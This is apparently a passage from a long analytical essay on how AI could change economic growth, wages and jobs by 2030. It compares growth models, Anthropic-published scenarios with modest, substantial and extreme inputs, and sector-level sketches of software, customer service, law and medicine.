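| Returns to research (λ/β) | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Time to a thousandfold improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12 months | 24 months | 25 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.25 | 12 months | 7 months | 6 years |
| 2 | 12 months | 3 months | 3 years |

In the last two rows, the equation makes efficiency infinite at a finite date, although physical limits would stop the growth before then. Nobody knows which row applies. The DeepMind paper notes that returns to research at the frontier of AI are hard to estimate, and uses data from ordinary software instead.

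The equation also leaves out experiments, which need computers. If the number of AI researchers doubles while the number of computers stays the same, each researcher has half as much computing power, and R less than doubles.

AI could relieve that shortage by designing better chips and helping to produce more of them. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* puts the chance that the software loop can sustain acceleration by itself at about 50%, compared with about 65% for better chip technology and 80% for greater chip production. These figures are judgements. The loops can also sustain acceleration together when each is too weak to do so alone. For example, if 10% more research eventually makes software 6% more efficient and chips 5% better, the gains multiply to 1.06 × 1.05 = 1.113. That allows 11.3% more research, which is more than the initial 10%, so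 progress accelerates. The chip loops have better odds than the software loop, but they are slower because a chip factory takes years to build.

### Copying workers and reinvesting what they produce

Training a new engineer takes decades, while a company that has one capable model can run it as many times as its computers allow. A hundred thousand copies running day and night put in as many hours as 420,000 people on a 40-hour week. That would be an enormous research laboratory, but only about 0.25% of the American workforce. To change GDP, companies would have to build far more computers, and that depends on how much of its output the economy reinvests:

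growth of capital = share of output invested × output per dollar of capital − depreciation

In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) start their simulations with 20% of output invested, 40 cents of output a year per dollar of capital, and 5% depreciation. Capital therefore grows by 0.20 × 0.40 − 0.05 = 3% a year. Ordinarily, investing more brings diminishing returns because there are only so many people to work with the new machines.

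If machines did all the work, output would rise in step with their number. Suppose each dollar of capital then produced 80 cents of output a year, the economy invested 40% of its output, and 5% of capital wore out each year. Growth would be 0.40 × 0.80 − 0.05 = 27% a year, even without new inventions. Trammell and Korinek similarly conclude in their review of the theory that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically, while automating research alone might not. Superhuman AI researchers would therefore produce explosive growth only if their work soon reached factories, building sites and hospitals.

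### What three growth models predict

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh rank tasks by how much computing they require. The limit of what machines can do rises exponentially, and in the main AGI scenario they can do all work within twenty years. According to Cunningham, growth then reaches about 18% a year and wages fall by about 85%. While some tasks still need people, labour is scarce and workers share in the gains. Past a certain threshold, machines can replace them, and a worker earns no more than it would cost to have a machine do the job.

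In the faster scenario, full automation takes five years and output doubles every four years, compared with every 4.2 years at the main scenario's 18% growth. Faster automation therefore brings rapid growth sooner but doesn't raise the growth rate much. Counting from the paper's publication in March 2024, the faster scenario reaches full automation in 2029 and the main one in 2044. When Korinek and Suh also let AI automate research, growth keeps accelerating once automation has gone far enough.

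*GATE* (2025), a model by Ege Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI, includes the decision of how much to invest in AI. Spending buys computing power, and research makes that computing power more effective. The model uses the amount of effective computing power to calculate the share of tasks that AI can do. AI's work on those tasks produces output, and part of that output is spent on more computers. With default settings, world output is growing by 30% a year by 2035.

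This result is very sensitive to the model's settings. Cunningham quotes one result with growth above 20% when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, and another with 12% growth at 40%. The model also assumes that an all-seeing planner chooses how much to invest, and the best choice for 2025 was about $25 trillion, more than four-fifths of US GDP. Actual investment was far lower, so the real economy is already behind the model's timetable. Erdil himself has said that "my timelines for that kind of growth are longer", and pointed to uncertainty about the model.

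The most recent of the three, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), models several connected research sectors. Better software improves hardware research, and better hardware improves software research. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns.

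In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and just 5% of tasks in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. But the six years start only once AI does all software research, which is far beyond the 1.6-fold speed-up implied by METR's estimate. Even if AI reached that point at the end of 2026, the six years would run to the end of 2032.

### How much output rises when half of all tasks are free

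The growth economist Charles Jones takes the possibility of transformation seriously but expects it to be slow. In *AI and Our Economic Future*, he calls faster growth "distinctly possible". But he notes that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s and are nowhere near 100 million times more productive, because somebody still has to decide what to calculate. He compares such tasks to the weak links in a chain, and argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that growth will accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of them.

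The size of the effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Take an economy that spends half its money on office tasks and half on hands-on tasks, and produces 100 units of each. If σ is 0.5, total output is:

1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ office output + 0.5 ÷ hands-on output)

Total output starts at 100. Doubling office output raises the total to 133, and quadrupling it raises the total to 160. If AI makes office tasks free and unlimited, the total reaches its maximum of 200.

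For other values, Jones and Tonetti derive a general formula, where s is the share of spending on the tasks that become free:

output is multiplied by (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

They use 0.3 for σ in most of their work. Making half of all tasks free then raises output by only 35%.

| Share of spending on tasks that become free | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
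| One third (half of all labour) | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Half | 1.35 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

The formula holds the output of the remaining tasks constant, so it leaves out any work that the people AI replaces go on to do. If all of them, with their equipment, moved to hands-on work and did it as well as the people already there, hands-on output would double, and the gain at σ = 0.3 would be 2.7 times instead of 1.35. Few accountants could become competent electricians or nurses by 2030, so 1.35 is the better guide for this decade and 2.7 for the long run.

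Even a 35% gain would be transformative if it came quickly. Spread over four years, it would add nearly 8 percentage points a year to growth. Weak links alone therefore do not rule out an economic transformation by 2030, and the low forecasts also depend on slow automation.

Jones and Tonetti base their expectation of slow automation on history. They estimate that if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, total factor productivity growth in the US private sector up to 2023 would have been 87% lower. In their account, growth came mostly from giving more tasks to machines, which improve much faster than people do. But they asked ChatGPT to estimate when machines took over each task, a method they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, machines may have improved only 0.1 percentage points a year faster than people, instead of 3.6.

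In their simulations, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be at a constant growth rate. An earlier version of the paper had output 4% higher by 2040. According to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), assumptions about weak links largely explain why these projections are so far from what AI researchers expect.

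In one simulation, if machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, annual growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. But the simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the American norm, so its 6% for 2030 assumes faster growth that should already have begun.

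The historical pattern is also closer to an explosion than its slow start suggests. Jones and Tonetti combine all the feedback in their model into one number, and growth explodes if that number exceeds 1. It is 2.06 with the computer industry's rate of improvement and 0.95 with the historical rate. At 0.95, growth eventually settles at 19% a year, but nobody alive today would see it get there. That long-run rate is very sensitive to the feedback number, and would be 9% at 0.90.

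### Automating the bottlenecks by 2030 or by 2040

The usual reply to Jones is that machines will take over the weak links too. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, points out that automating the last tasks removes the last bottlenecks. In the table above, at σ = 0.3, freeing the first half of all tasks multiplies output by 1.35, and freeing the next 45% multiplies it by another 2.7. The review concludes that bottlenecks are unlikely to prevent explosive growth if full automation is possible, but that slow automation is a more compelling objection, because the same gains spread over many decades would not be explosive.

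The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expects AI to speed up automation itself. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) introduces its question with a passage in which he concedes that robotics may take longer than office work, and that society may choose to move slowly in medicine and law. But he expects millions of automated researchers to solve the remaining problems. Davidson and colleagues (2026) find that bottlenecks do not prevent an explosion if the automation of tasks advances fast enough.

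Robots would have to do most of the remaining work, and they take time to build. If 100,000 robots, each able to replace one worker, existed at the start of 2027 and their number doubled every year, there would be 800,000 by the start of 2030, enough to replace about 0.5% of the American workforce. There would be 26 million by 2035, enough to replace 15%, and about 820 million by 2040, nearly five times the workforce. At that rate, robots could remove the physical bottleneck by 2040 but would barely reduce it by 2030.

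Research outside computing faces similar delays. Epoch AI notes that any drug that gets through clinical trials by 2030 is already in development, so AI's contribution to new medicines is unlikely to reach patients by then under current rules. It expects more progress by 2030 in software and mathematics than in fields that need physical experiments.

The table compares the growth rates by date. The figures for Korinek and Suh and for GATE come from models and are not forecasts for a particular year.

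| Source | Growth around 2030 | Growth later |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti, historical pattern | about 2% | 2.5% by 2075 |
| Epoch AI (Sevilla and Edelman) | about 4% | 10% by 2035 |
| Jones and Tonetti, computer industry's pace | 6% | nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Korinek and Suh, twenty-year automation | – | 18%, with full automation by 2044 |
| GATE, default settings | – | 30% by 2035 |

For 2030, the forecast by Epoch AI's researchers is only about two percentage points above the most cautious simulation. This would be a substantial boost, but well short of the 15% in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues. Forecasts for 2040 differ much more. In a later version of the Jones and Tonetti paper, the fastest scenario reaches 13% by 2040. Responding to that version in *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects at least 30%, mainly because he thinks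 automation will happen sooner than Jones allows.

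## Three versions of 2030 worked out in one economic model

In September 2026, Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and three colleagues used a single model of the US economy to work out modest, substantial and extreme change by 2030, so the three scenarios differ only in their inputs. They write that the scenarios are not predictions, and they assign them no probabilities. The Anthropic Institute published the paper, and Anthropic sells AI. Acemoglu and seventeen other economists commented on a draft, though Anthropic did not ask them to endorse the conclusions.

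The model divides workers into two groups. About 62% have cognitive jobs in management, the professions, sales and offices. The rest have jobs such as building, driving and cooking, which AI doesn't affect directly. The division is crude, since it puts registered nurses and schoolteachers with the cognitive workers.

### The five inputs

Take the job of reviewing contracts. Five numbers describe what AI does to work like this across the economy:

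- **Tasks affected** is the share of all work, weighted by pay, that AI can do or speed up.
- **Adoption** is the share of that work for which people actually use AI, such as the fraction of contracts that firms review with it.
- **Gain per use** measures how much cheaper AI makes each review.
- **Automation share** is the fraction of AI-assisted reviews that AI does outright, without a lawyer.
- **New tasks** is the number of new tasks for people that appear for every task AI takes over.

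| Input | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks affected | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Adoption | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Gain per use (logarithm) | 0.30–0.45 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Automation share | as in 2030 | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks per task automated | as in 2030 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

A gain of 0.30 means a worker or machine gets 35% more done for the same cost. A gain of 0.45 means 57% more, and 0.80 means 123% more. Even the extreme figure is half the 1.6 that Anthropic's economists had estimated from Claude conversations a year earlier.

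The mid-2026 values come from data on AI use, but the 2030 values are assumptions, some of them based on history. New tasks appeared about as fast as machines took over old ones between 1947 and 1987, and about half as fast over the next thirty years. The modest scenario continues the later pattern. About half of conversations on Claude's website already look like automation, and so does about three-quarters of use by businesses that connect their own software to Claude.

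### From the inputs to productivity

The gain in total factor productivity (TFP) is approximately:

labour's share of income × tasks affected × adoption × gain per use

- Modest: 0.6 × 0.20 × 0.20 × 0.30 ≈ 0.007
- Substantial: 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 ≈ 0.032
- Extreme: 0.6 × 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.144

This is Acemoglu's method again, based on Hulten's theorem, and the modest scenario uses almost the same numbers as he did. The main difference is that Acemoglu spreads his gain over ten years, while the modest scenario reaches a similar total by the start of 2030.

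The extreme gain is twenty times the modest one, although no input to the formula more than triples. Much of the disagreement between forecasters could therefore come from moderate differences in several inputs, which are multiplied together.

The exact solutions are 0.7%, 3.1% and 13.4%. The formula works well for the first two. For the extreme scenario it gives 0.144 in logarithms, or 15.5%, which is about two percentage points too high because the formula keeps spending shares fixed and so leaves out the Baumol effect.

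### Why GDP rises by more than TFP

GDP in 2030 is 1.6%, 8.3% or 32.4% higher than it would be without AI, at least twice the TFP gain in each case. The rest of the increase comes from additional capital, mainly the computers that do the automated work.

Suppose a firm pays $100 for a contract review, and AI cuts the cost to $64. The saving is $36 whether AI helps a lawyer or replaces one, so the effect on TFP is the same. Most of the $64 is still wages if AI helps the lawyer, but if AI does the whole review, the $64 pays for the use of computers and software, and the economy needs more of them. The lawyer can then produce something else, so GDP rises by more than the saving.

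In the substantial scenario, the capital stock is 13.8% larger than it would be without AI. Capital earns about 40% of income, so the extra capital adds roughly 5.5 percentage points to GDP, on top of the 3.1 points from TFP. Higher unemployment lowers GDP by about half a point. The total is close to the 8.3% GDP gain in the model.

This much investment is a demanding assumption. The model's capital stock is about 3.5 times GDP, or around $117 trillion in 2030 without AI. The substantial scenario adds about $16 trillion, mostly between mid-2026 and the start of 2030. That requires about $4 trillion a year on top of ordinary investment, an increase of about half. The extreme scenario needs roughly $18 trillion a year, more than half of today's US GDP. Nothing in the model prevents such investment, since it doesn't include people's decisions about how much to save, and some of the money could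 come from abroad. Without the additional capital, GDP in the substantial scenario would rise only by the TFP gain of roughly 3%.

### Jobs and wages in 2030

| Result at the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Average wage, relative to no AI | – | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Cognitive wages, relative to no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
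| Other wages, relative to no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour's share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

Of every 100 people in the labour force, about 60 have cognitive jobs today, 36 have other jobs and four are unemployed. In the extreme scenario, about 47 have cognitive jobs by 2030, 41 have other jobs and 12 are unemployed. AI does almost half of what cognitive workers did before, so employers want fewer of them at the old wage. Cognitive workers also struggle to move into other jobs, because the scenario assumes that searching for work outside their old group is only 4% as effective as searching within it, compared with 17% in normal times.

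Wages rise in the other jobs because demand for what they produce grows as the economy gets richer, and few people can move into those jobs quickly. Anthropic gives the example of construction. If AI speeds up designs and permits, developers start more projects and compete for the same builders.

In the model, displaced workers who switch to a new group immediately earn that group's full wage. In reality, displaced workers who find new jobs typically lose 10–20% of their pay, and those who change occupation lose the most, so the model understates their losses.

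Workers as a whole gain almost nothing in the extreme scenario. GDP is 32.4% higher than it would be without AI, but workers' share of it falls from about 60% to 45.2%, so their total income barely changes (0.452 × 1.324 ≈ 0.60). Owners of capital receive nearly all of the additional output. Keeping cognitive workers' total income at its no-AI level would require transfers of about 9% of GDP, roughly the cost of Social Security and Medicare combined.

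### Why faster research adds so little by 2030

In the model, AI also speeds up the discovery of new ideas that make all workers more productive. In the extreme scenario, this raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030.

The effect is small because research receives a fixed share of GDP on any given date, so AI expands research only by expanding the economy. GDP rises by almost a third, and so does the research budget. But the stock of ideas initially grows at only 1.67% a year, and new ideas get harder to find, so the larger budget raises that growth rate to only 2.02%. If the larger budget lasted for decades, the stock would end up about 10% higher.

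But we can learn little from this result about what automated AI research could do. In the model, research makes people more productive without improving AI or automating more tasks. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that any gains from AI improving itself are already "hard-coded" into the gain per use. The extreme scenario would probably require self-improving AI, so it assumes self-improvement, and the model cannot be used to test whether that will happen.

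Korinek is also an author of Davidson and colleagues' model, which does include this feedback and can produce explosive growth. Fortune (2026) reported that Peter McCrory, who co-wrote the Anthropic paper with Korinek, conceded in July 2026 that AI that automates innovation could bring about something like a singularity, but that he did not expect it soon. More than one reviewer thought the scenarios understated how much AI could speed up technological progress.

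### How much the results depend on capital and wages

Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3% for every 1% rise in the price of renting capital. They admit that this is more growth than five years of saving at historical rates would provide. They chose this figure because much of the new capital is computing equipment, which companies can finance worldwide and build within a year or two.

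If capital grows by only 1% for each 1% rise in its rental price, the extreme scenario's GDP gain falls from 32% to 21%, and the average wage goes from 9.7% above the no-AI path to 9.2% below it. If capital is available without limit at today's price, GDP rises by 43% and the average wage by 30%. The substantial scenario is less sensitive to the supply of capital, with GDP gains ranging from 6.4% to 10.0%, but the average wage also falls if capital is scarce.

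The paper also describes a version of the substantial scenario that is much worse for workers. AI is just as capable and widely used, but it automates 90% of the work it affects and creates no new tasks. Capital is also scarce. GDP still rises by 7.2%, while workers' total income falls by an amount equal to 4.3% of GDP. Protecting cognitive workers' income would take 84% of the economy's gain.

The second robustness check varies how quickly cognitive wages adjust. In the main results, half of the gap between the actual wage and the wage at which everybody would have a job closes each year. The table shows the extreme scenario's results at other speeds.

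| Speed of wage adjustment | Cognitive wages, relative to no AI | Cognitive unemployment | GDP, relative to no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | −42.2% | 2.6% | +36.6% |
| Half the gap in one year | −11.5% | 17.9% | +32.4% |
| Half the gap in seven years | +2.8% | 24.0% | +29.2% |

This choice hardly affects the GDP forecast, but it almost completely determines the unemployment forecast. The evidence on wages is mixed. Employers rarely cut the pay of people who stay in their jobs, but the wages of new hires respond quickly to the market. The 17.9% figure is therefore one point in a very wide range, even if every assumption about AI is right.

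Neither check varies how easily people substitute one task for another, which largely determines whether cognitive jobs shrink. Suppose AI makes a lawyer 57% more productive at reviewing contracts, so each review takes 36% less time. With the model's elasticity of substitution of 0.5, clients order 25% more reviews, and lawyers spend 20% fewer hours on them. With an elasticity of 1.5, clients would order 96% more, and lawyers would spend 25% more hours. Published estimates of the elasticity range from below one to above one. Some of the reviewers questioned whether the exposed occupations would shrink. Radiology is one of those occupations, and the number of radiologists at the Mayo Clinic is growing.

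### Robots, recessions and better products

The model stops at 2030 mainly because it assumes no rapid progress in robotics. That assumption probably matters little before then, because robots take too long to build to replace many workers so soon. Over a longer period it would matter a great deal, since a one-third rise in builders' wages would give firms a strong reason to automate building work too.

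Leaving out recessions is a more serious problem for the extreme scenario. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*, points out that the model calculates how much the economy can produce but not whether anyone can buy it. People who lose their jobs spend less, which can put others out of work. In the extreme scenario, workers' total income is the same as without AI, so the demand for a third more output has to come from investment and the owners of capital. A sudden fall in investment could then cause a recession even while the technology kept improving. The model also leaves out the boost to demand from building data centres, which would raise GDP in the short run.

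Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* adds political obstacles, such as opposition to data centres or demands to pause AI development. These would restrict the capital that much of the GDP gain depends on.

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas reject double-digit growth within the next decade altogether. By Nolan's account, they note that becoming ten times richer in 15 years takes growth of 16.6% a year, which would make the world 100 times richer in 30 years. Moll lists five conditions for a growth explosion:

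- Automation spreads much faster than it has in the past.
- People keep spending on whatever AI makes cheap.
- There is enough demand for all the new output.
- No major cyber incident destroys trust and investment.
- AI improves itself through automated research.

The arithmetic about 30 years is a weak objection to the extreme scenario, which reaches 15.4% only in its last year and doesn't cover later years. The list of conditions is a stronger objection. The model already accounts for people spending a smaller share of their money on what AI makes cheap, but it takes the speed of automation and AI's improvement as given, and it assumes there will be no shortages of demand or major disruptions.

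Another omission could make the estimates too low. In the model, AI affects GDP only by making existing work cheaper, so any further gains from better or entirely new products are left out. Some of these gains may also be hard to find in official figures. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 459*, describes a paper by economists at Anthropic and elsewhere that puts the growth of the American "AI economy" at 2,000% a year and tries to explain why so little of it is visible in GDP.

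### When the scenarios separate, and what separates them

All three scenarios start from the same estimates of tasks affected and adoption in mid-2026. Multiplying the two gives the share of the economy's work done with AI, which was 1.4% then. The paper's growth curves imply the following shares for later years.

| Start of year | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1.6% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
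| 2028 | 2.2% | 3.9% | 7.5% |
| 2029 | 3.0% | 7.1% | 17% |
| 2030 | 4% | 12% | 30% |

At the start of 2027 the scenarios differ by one percentage point, far less than surveys of AI use differ. A year later the share in the extreme scenario is more than three times the share in the modest one. Korinek told Axios that the next year or two will show how quickly AI's abilities, its use and its productivity gains are growing, although other economic shocks could hide the early signs.

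The starting point may be too low. According to the FRED Blog, American workers already used generative AI during 6.3% of their working hours in the spring of 2026, more than the modest scenario's figure for 2030. The two measures differ, because a worker can use AI for an hour without AI doing an hour's work. The paper also counts at half its value any work in which AI only assists, and ignores tasks where AI use is rare. Still, the comparison supports the reviewers who thought the modest scenario understated what was already visible in the data.

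The table shows which input matters most by starting from the modest scenario and raising one input at a time to its extreme value. It uses the paper's equations for an economy in which workers change jobs freely.

| Change to the modest scenario | GDP in 2030, relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| None | +1.6% |
| Adoption rises to 60% | +4.9% |
| Tasks affected rise to 50% | +4.1% |
| Gain per use rises to 0.80 | +2.7% |
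| No new tasks appear | +2.4% |
| Automation share rises to 90% | +2.1% |
| Adoption and tasks affected both rise | +13% |
| All five change | +43% |

Adoption has the largest effect of any input. It also differs most between the modest and substantial scenarios, doubling while tasks affected and the gain per use rise by only half. Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects AI to keep improving very quickly but to spread through the economy more slowly than people think. If AI affected half of all tasks and more than doubled productivity on them, but adoption stayed at the modest scenario's 20%, the TFP formula would give a gain of about 5% by 2030, a third of the extreme figure.

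## Work, firms and products in 2030 if language models are adopted gradually

In the modest scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI plays a part in 4% of the economy's work at the start of 2030, and GDP is about ten months of ordinary growth higher than it would have been without AI. It is hard to tell from these figures what people would do at work or what they could buy, but several organisations have tried to describe such an economy in words.

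### Published scenarios of a slower 2030

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which civil servants use to test policies, gives the fullest description of gradual adoption. It assigns no probabilities to its five scenarios. Technical progress slows in two of them. In one of these, "Slow Burn", AI systems write nearly all code and do many routine digital jobs as well as people, but they remain weak at open-ended work and original ideas. Firms use them widely but give them little autonomy, because the systems still make mistakes, liability is unclear and much of the public is hostile.

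AI has the same abilities in "Open Frontier" as in the other scenario, but open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt, have nearly caught up with the best commercial ones. Firms fit them into their work cheaply and trust them with more of it. The two scenarios therefore show that the same technology could have different effects, but the size of the difference is unclear. The summary of the scenarios describes Open Frontier's economic gains as modest, the full account describes them as considerable, and neither gives a figure.

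Two scenarios in the World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) assume gradual technical progress, with outcomes that depend on workers' skills. In "Co-Pilot Economy", most workers have learned to use AI, and productivity grows faster than the recent world average of 1.5% a year. In "Stalled Progress", most workers lack these skills, so a few firms pull ahead while the rest gain little.

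*The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, includes a scenario called "Plateau", in which developers run short of good training data, investors lose interest, and the industry turns to small, cheap models that run on phones. The scenario ends either calmly or with a late breakthrough that leads to a powerful open-weight model, which hackers use with its safeguards removed. The oldest of these scenarios comes from the *Conference Report* of Threshold 2030, a conference of 30 economists, policy experts and forecasters in Boston in October 2024. The report describes three levels of AI ability in 2030, the lowest of which is a modest improvement on the models available in 2024.

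| Scenario | AI in 2030 | How firms use it | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Writes nearly all code, weak on open-ended work | Widely, with little autonomy | Less hiring, mostly of junior staff |
| Open Frontier | Same as in Slow Burn | More deeply, with more autonomy | Layoffs of junior staff and some managers |
| Co-Pilot Economy | Improves gradually | Widely but shallowly | Routine tasks go, mixed roles grow |
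| Stalled Progress | Improves gradually | Patchily, to fill skill gaps | Displaced workers move to less secure jobs |
| Plateau, calm ending | Useful but narrow | After years of customisation | Most people have time to adapt |
| Threshold 2030, lowest level | Better chatbots that wait for instructions | Unevenly | Slightly more unemployment, lower pay in creative work |

In most of these accounts, AI does well-defined digital tasks while people set goals, negotiate and make sensitive decisions. Finance, technology and professional services tend to gain first. The accounts disagree about what slows adoption in other sectors. The Government Office for Science stresses trust, reliability and the law, the World Economic Forum stresses skills, and CFG stresses the technology's limits and a lack of money. Training would speed up adoption a lot if skills were the main obstacle, but would help little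 if firms feared lawsuits.

A shortage of computing power is a less likely cause of gradual adoption. Epoch AI estimated that on current trends the world will have computing power equal to 600 million of Nvidia's H100 chips by 2030. About three billion people work, for about a third of the time, and about a quarter of their tasks could be done remotely. Giving each worker one chip for those tasks would take 3 billion × ⅓ × ¼ = 250 million chips, less than half the total.

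Parts of these scenarios are already out of date. In Plateau, progress has levelled off by late 2026, but METR's tests show that it has sped up. In the lowest Threshold scenario, models still do not act on their own in 2030, but today's agents already do. Progress could still stall later, and the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* mentions an OECD paper that lists a stall as one of four plausible paths to 2030. Slow adoption is still a good reason to expect only modest change by 2030, but weak models no longer are. The Government Office for Science accepts that very capable AI could see limited use, although its scenarios generally assume that capability and use rise together.

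### An office of 100 people

In their modest scenario for 2030, Korinek and colleagues assume that AI can affect 32% of cognitive workers' tasks and that people use it for 20% of that work. In an office of 100 cognitive workers, such as an insurer's head office, 6.4% of the work would then involve AI, which is as much work as 6.4 full-time jobs.

AI does half of this work outright, which frees the hours of 3.2 workers. People do the other half with AI's help in 26% less time, which frees the hours of another 0.8, for a total of about four. One new task appears for every two that AI takes over, such as checking the system's decisions on claims, and these new tasks take up the hours of 1.6 workers.

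| Full-time workers' worth of hours | Modest | Substantial |
|---|---|---|
| Work done with AI | 6.4 | 19.2 |
| Freed because AI does the task | 3.2 | 14.4 |
| Freed because AI speeds up the worker | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| Total freed | 4.0 | 16.1 |
| Used up by new tasks | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Left over | 2.4 | 12.5 |

In the substantial column, AI affects 48% of tasks, and people use it for 40% of that work. It does three quarters of the work it is used for outright and cuts the time for the rest by 36%. One new task appears for every four that AI takes over. None of these numbers is extreme, but together they result in four times as many hours freed.

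In the modest case, the time saved would be easy to miss. Four per cent of a 40-hour week is about an hour and a half, which is too little to eliminate any one person's job. Some of that time would go into more careful work, longer breaks or another round of edits. An office could cut costs only by regrouping tasks so that whole jobs become unnecessary, or by taking on more business with the same staff.

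The calculation also assumes that nobody has to supervise the tasks AI does on its own. If checking them took a fifth of the time people used to spend doing them, the modest saving would fall from 4.0 to 3.4.

Jobs fall by less than freed hours because cheaper work attracts more orders. In the full model, cognitive employment at the start of 2030 is only 0.5% below its mid-2026 level in the modest scenario and 3.9% below it in the substantial one. (Part of the saving had also happened before mid-2026.)

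### Software and customer service

Software development is the furthest along. Agents already write most of the code at the leading AI companies, and in Slow Burn they write nearly all code everywhere by 2030. An engineer decides what to build, divides the work among several agents and checks on them occasionally. Epoch AI notes that people can check software quickly compared with the time AI saves, and that mistakes usually do little harm, which gives programming an advantage over most professional work.

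A company that sells software is still responsible to its customers when the software fails, so someone has to understand the code. Epoch AI compares supervising agents to supervising junior engineers, who occasionally need detailed help. In an eight-hour day, one engineer can supervise sixteen agents if each needs half an hour of attention, but only four if each needs two hours. Reliability therefore affects productivity much more than how fast agents write code. Work will still be slow on old, undocumented systems and on projects whose customers have not decided what they want.

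Participants at Threshold 2030 forecast that the number of programmers would fall by only 9% by 2030. With AI writing most of the code, the fall would be that small only if engineers kept plenty of other work or customers ordered far more software. Both are plausible. For example, a shop that couldn't afford its own stock-control program at $50,000 might order one at $5,000.

In customer service, AI answers routine questions, looks up orders, issues small refunds and passes everything else to a person. The business remains responsible for what the AI tells people. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Such rulings give firms a reason to limit what their AI can promise.

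The share of enquiries that AI handles can be larger than the share of labour it saves. Suppose a call centre receives 60 simple enquiries that take three minutes each and 40 difficult ones that take ten. If AI handles all the simple ones, it deals with 60% of enquiries but saves only 180 of 580 minutes, or 31%. The remaining staff spend all day on difficult calls, which may make the job better paid but more tiring. The Government Office for Science lists customer service, software and accountancy as the occupations that lose most in Slow Burn.

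### Law and accounting

In law and accounting firms, AI can search contracts for unusual clauses, match invoices to payments and write first drafts of letters and tax returns. In CFG's scenario, accountants rely on AI every day to reconcile financial statements.

A professional still has to sign work drafted with AI. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing cases ChatGPT had made up, which made clear that lawyers could not blame the software. Legal work is also harder to check than code. A lawyer can confirm in minutes that a cited case exists, but may have to repeat most of the research to be sure a draft has left nothing out. AI will therefore save the most time on work where errors are easy to see, such as reconciling two lists of payments, and the least on advice that depends on a client's circumstances.

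Negotiations, court timetables and clients' own delays limit how much faster a legal case can finish. Hourly billing may also discourage law firms from using AI. A firm that charges $400 an hour for a ten-hour job loses $1,600 in revenue if AI saves four hours, unless it switches to a fixed price or finds more clients. Small firms with fixed prices have a stronger reason to adopt AI than large ones that bill by the hour.

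AI use is already common in these professions, but it has not necessarily replaced much professional time. In Slow Burn, people who lose jobs in the most affected occupations often take large pay cuts when they change careers, and there are few new jobs in installing and auditing AI systems.

### Medicine and education

Anthropic describes a nurse's shift as a bundle of tasks. AI can record patients' vital signs and order supplies by itself, and it can help the nurse draft discharge instructions and plan the ward's schedule. It cannot bathe a patient. The nurse also gains new tasks, such as reviewing care plans that AI proposes.

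In the calm ending of Plateau, doctors use AI for diagnosis where the law allows it and learn to cross-check its recommendations. The doctor and the hospital would normally remain liable for the patient's care, which encourages them to keep a person in charge. Health care providers would adopt AI first for notes, letters and billing, where mistakes are less dangerous. Surveys of American doctors already show this pattern.

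Few health workers lose their jobs in either of the slow British scenarios, and the Threshold participants expected 6% more physicians by 2030. Much of the work has to be done in person. Hospitals can also use the time AI saves on paperwork to treat patients who would otherwise have waited, so they have less reason to cut staff than insurers have to cut back-office jobs.

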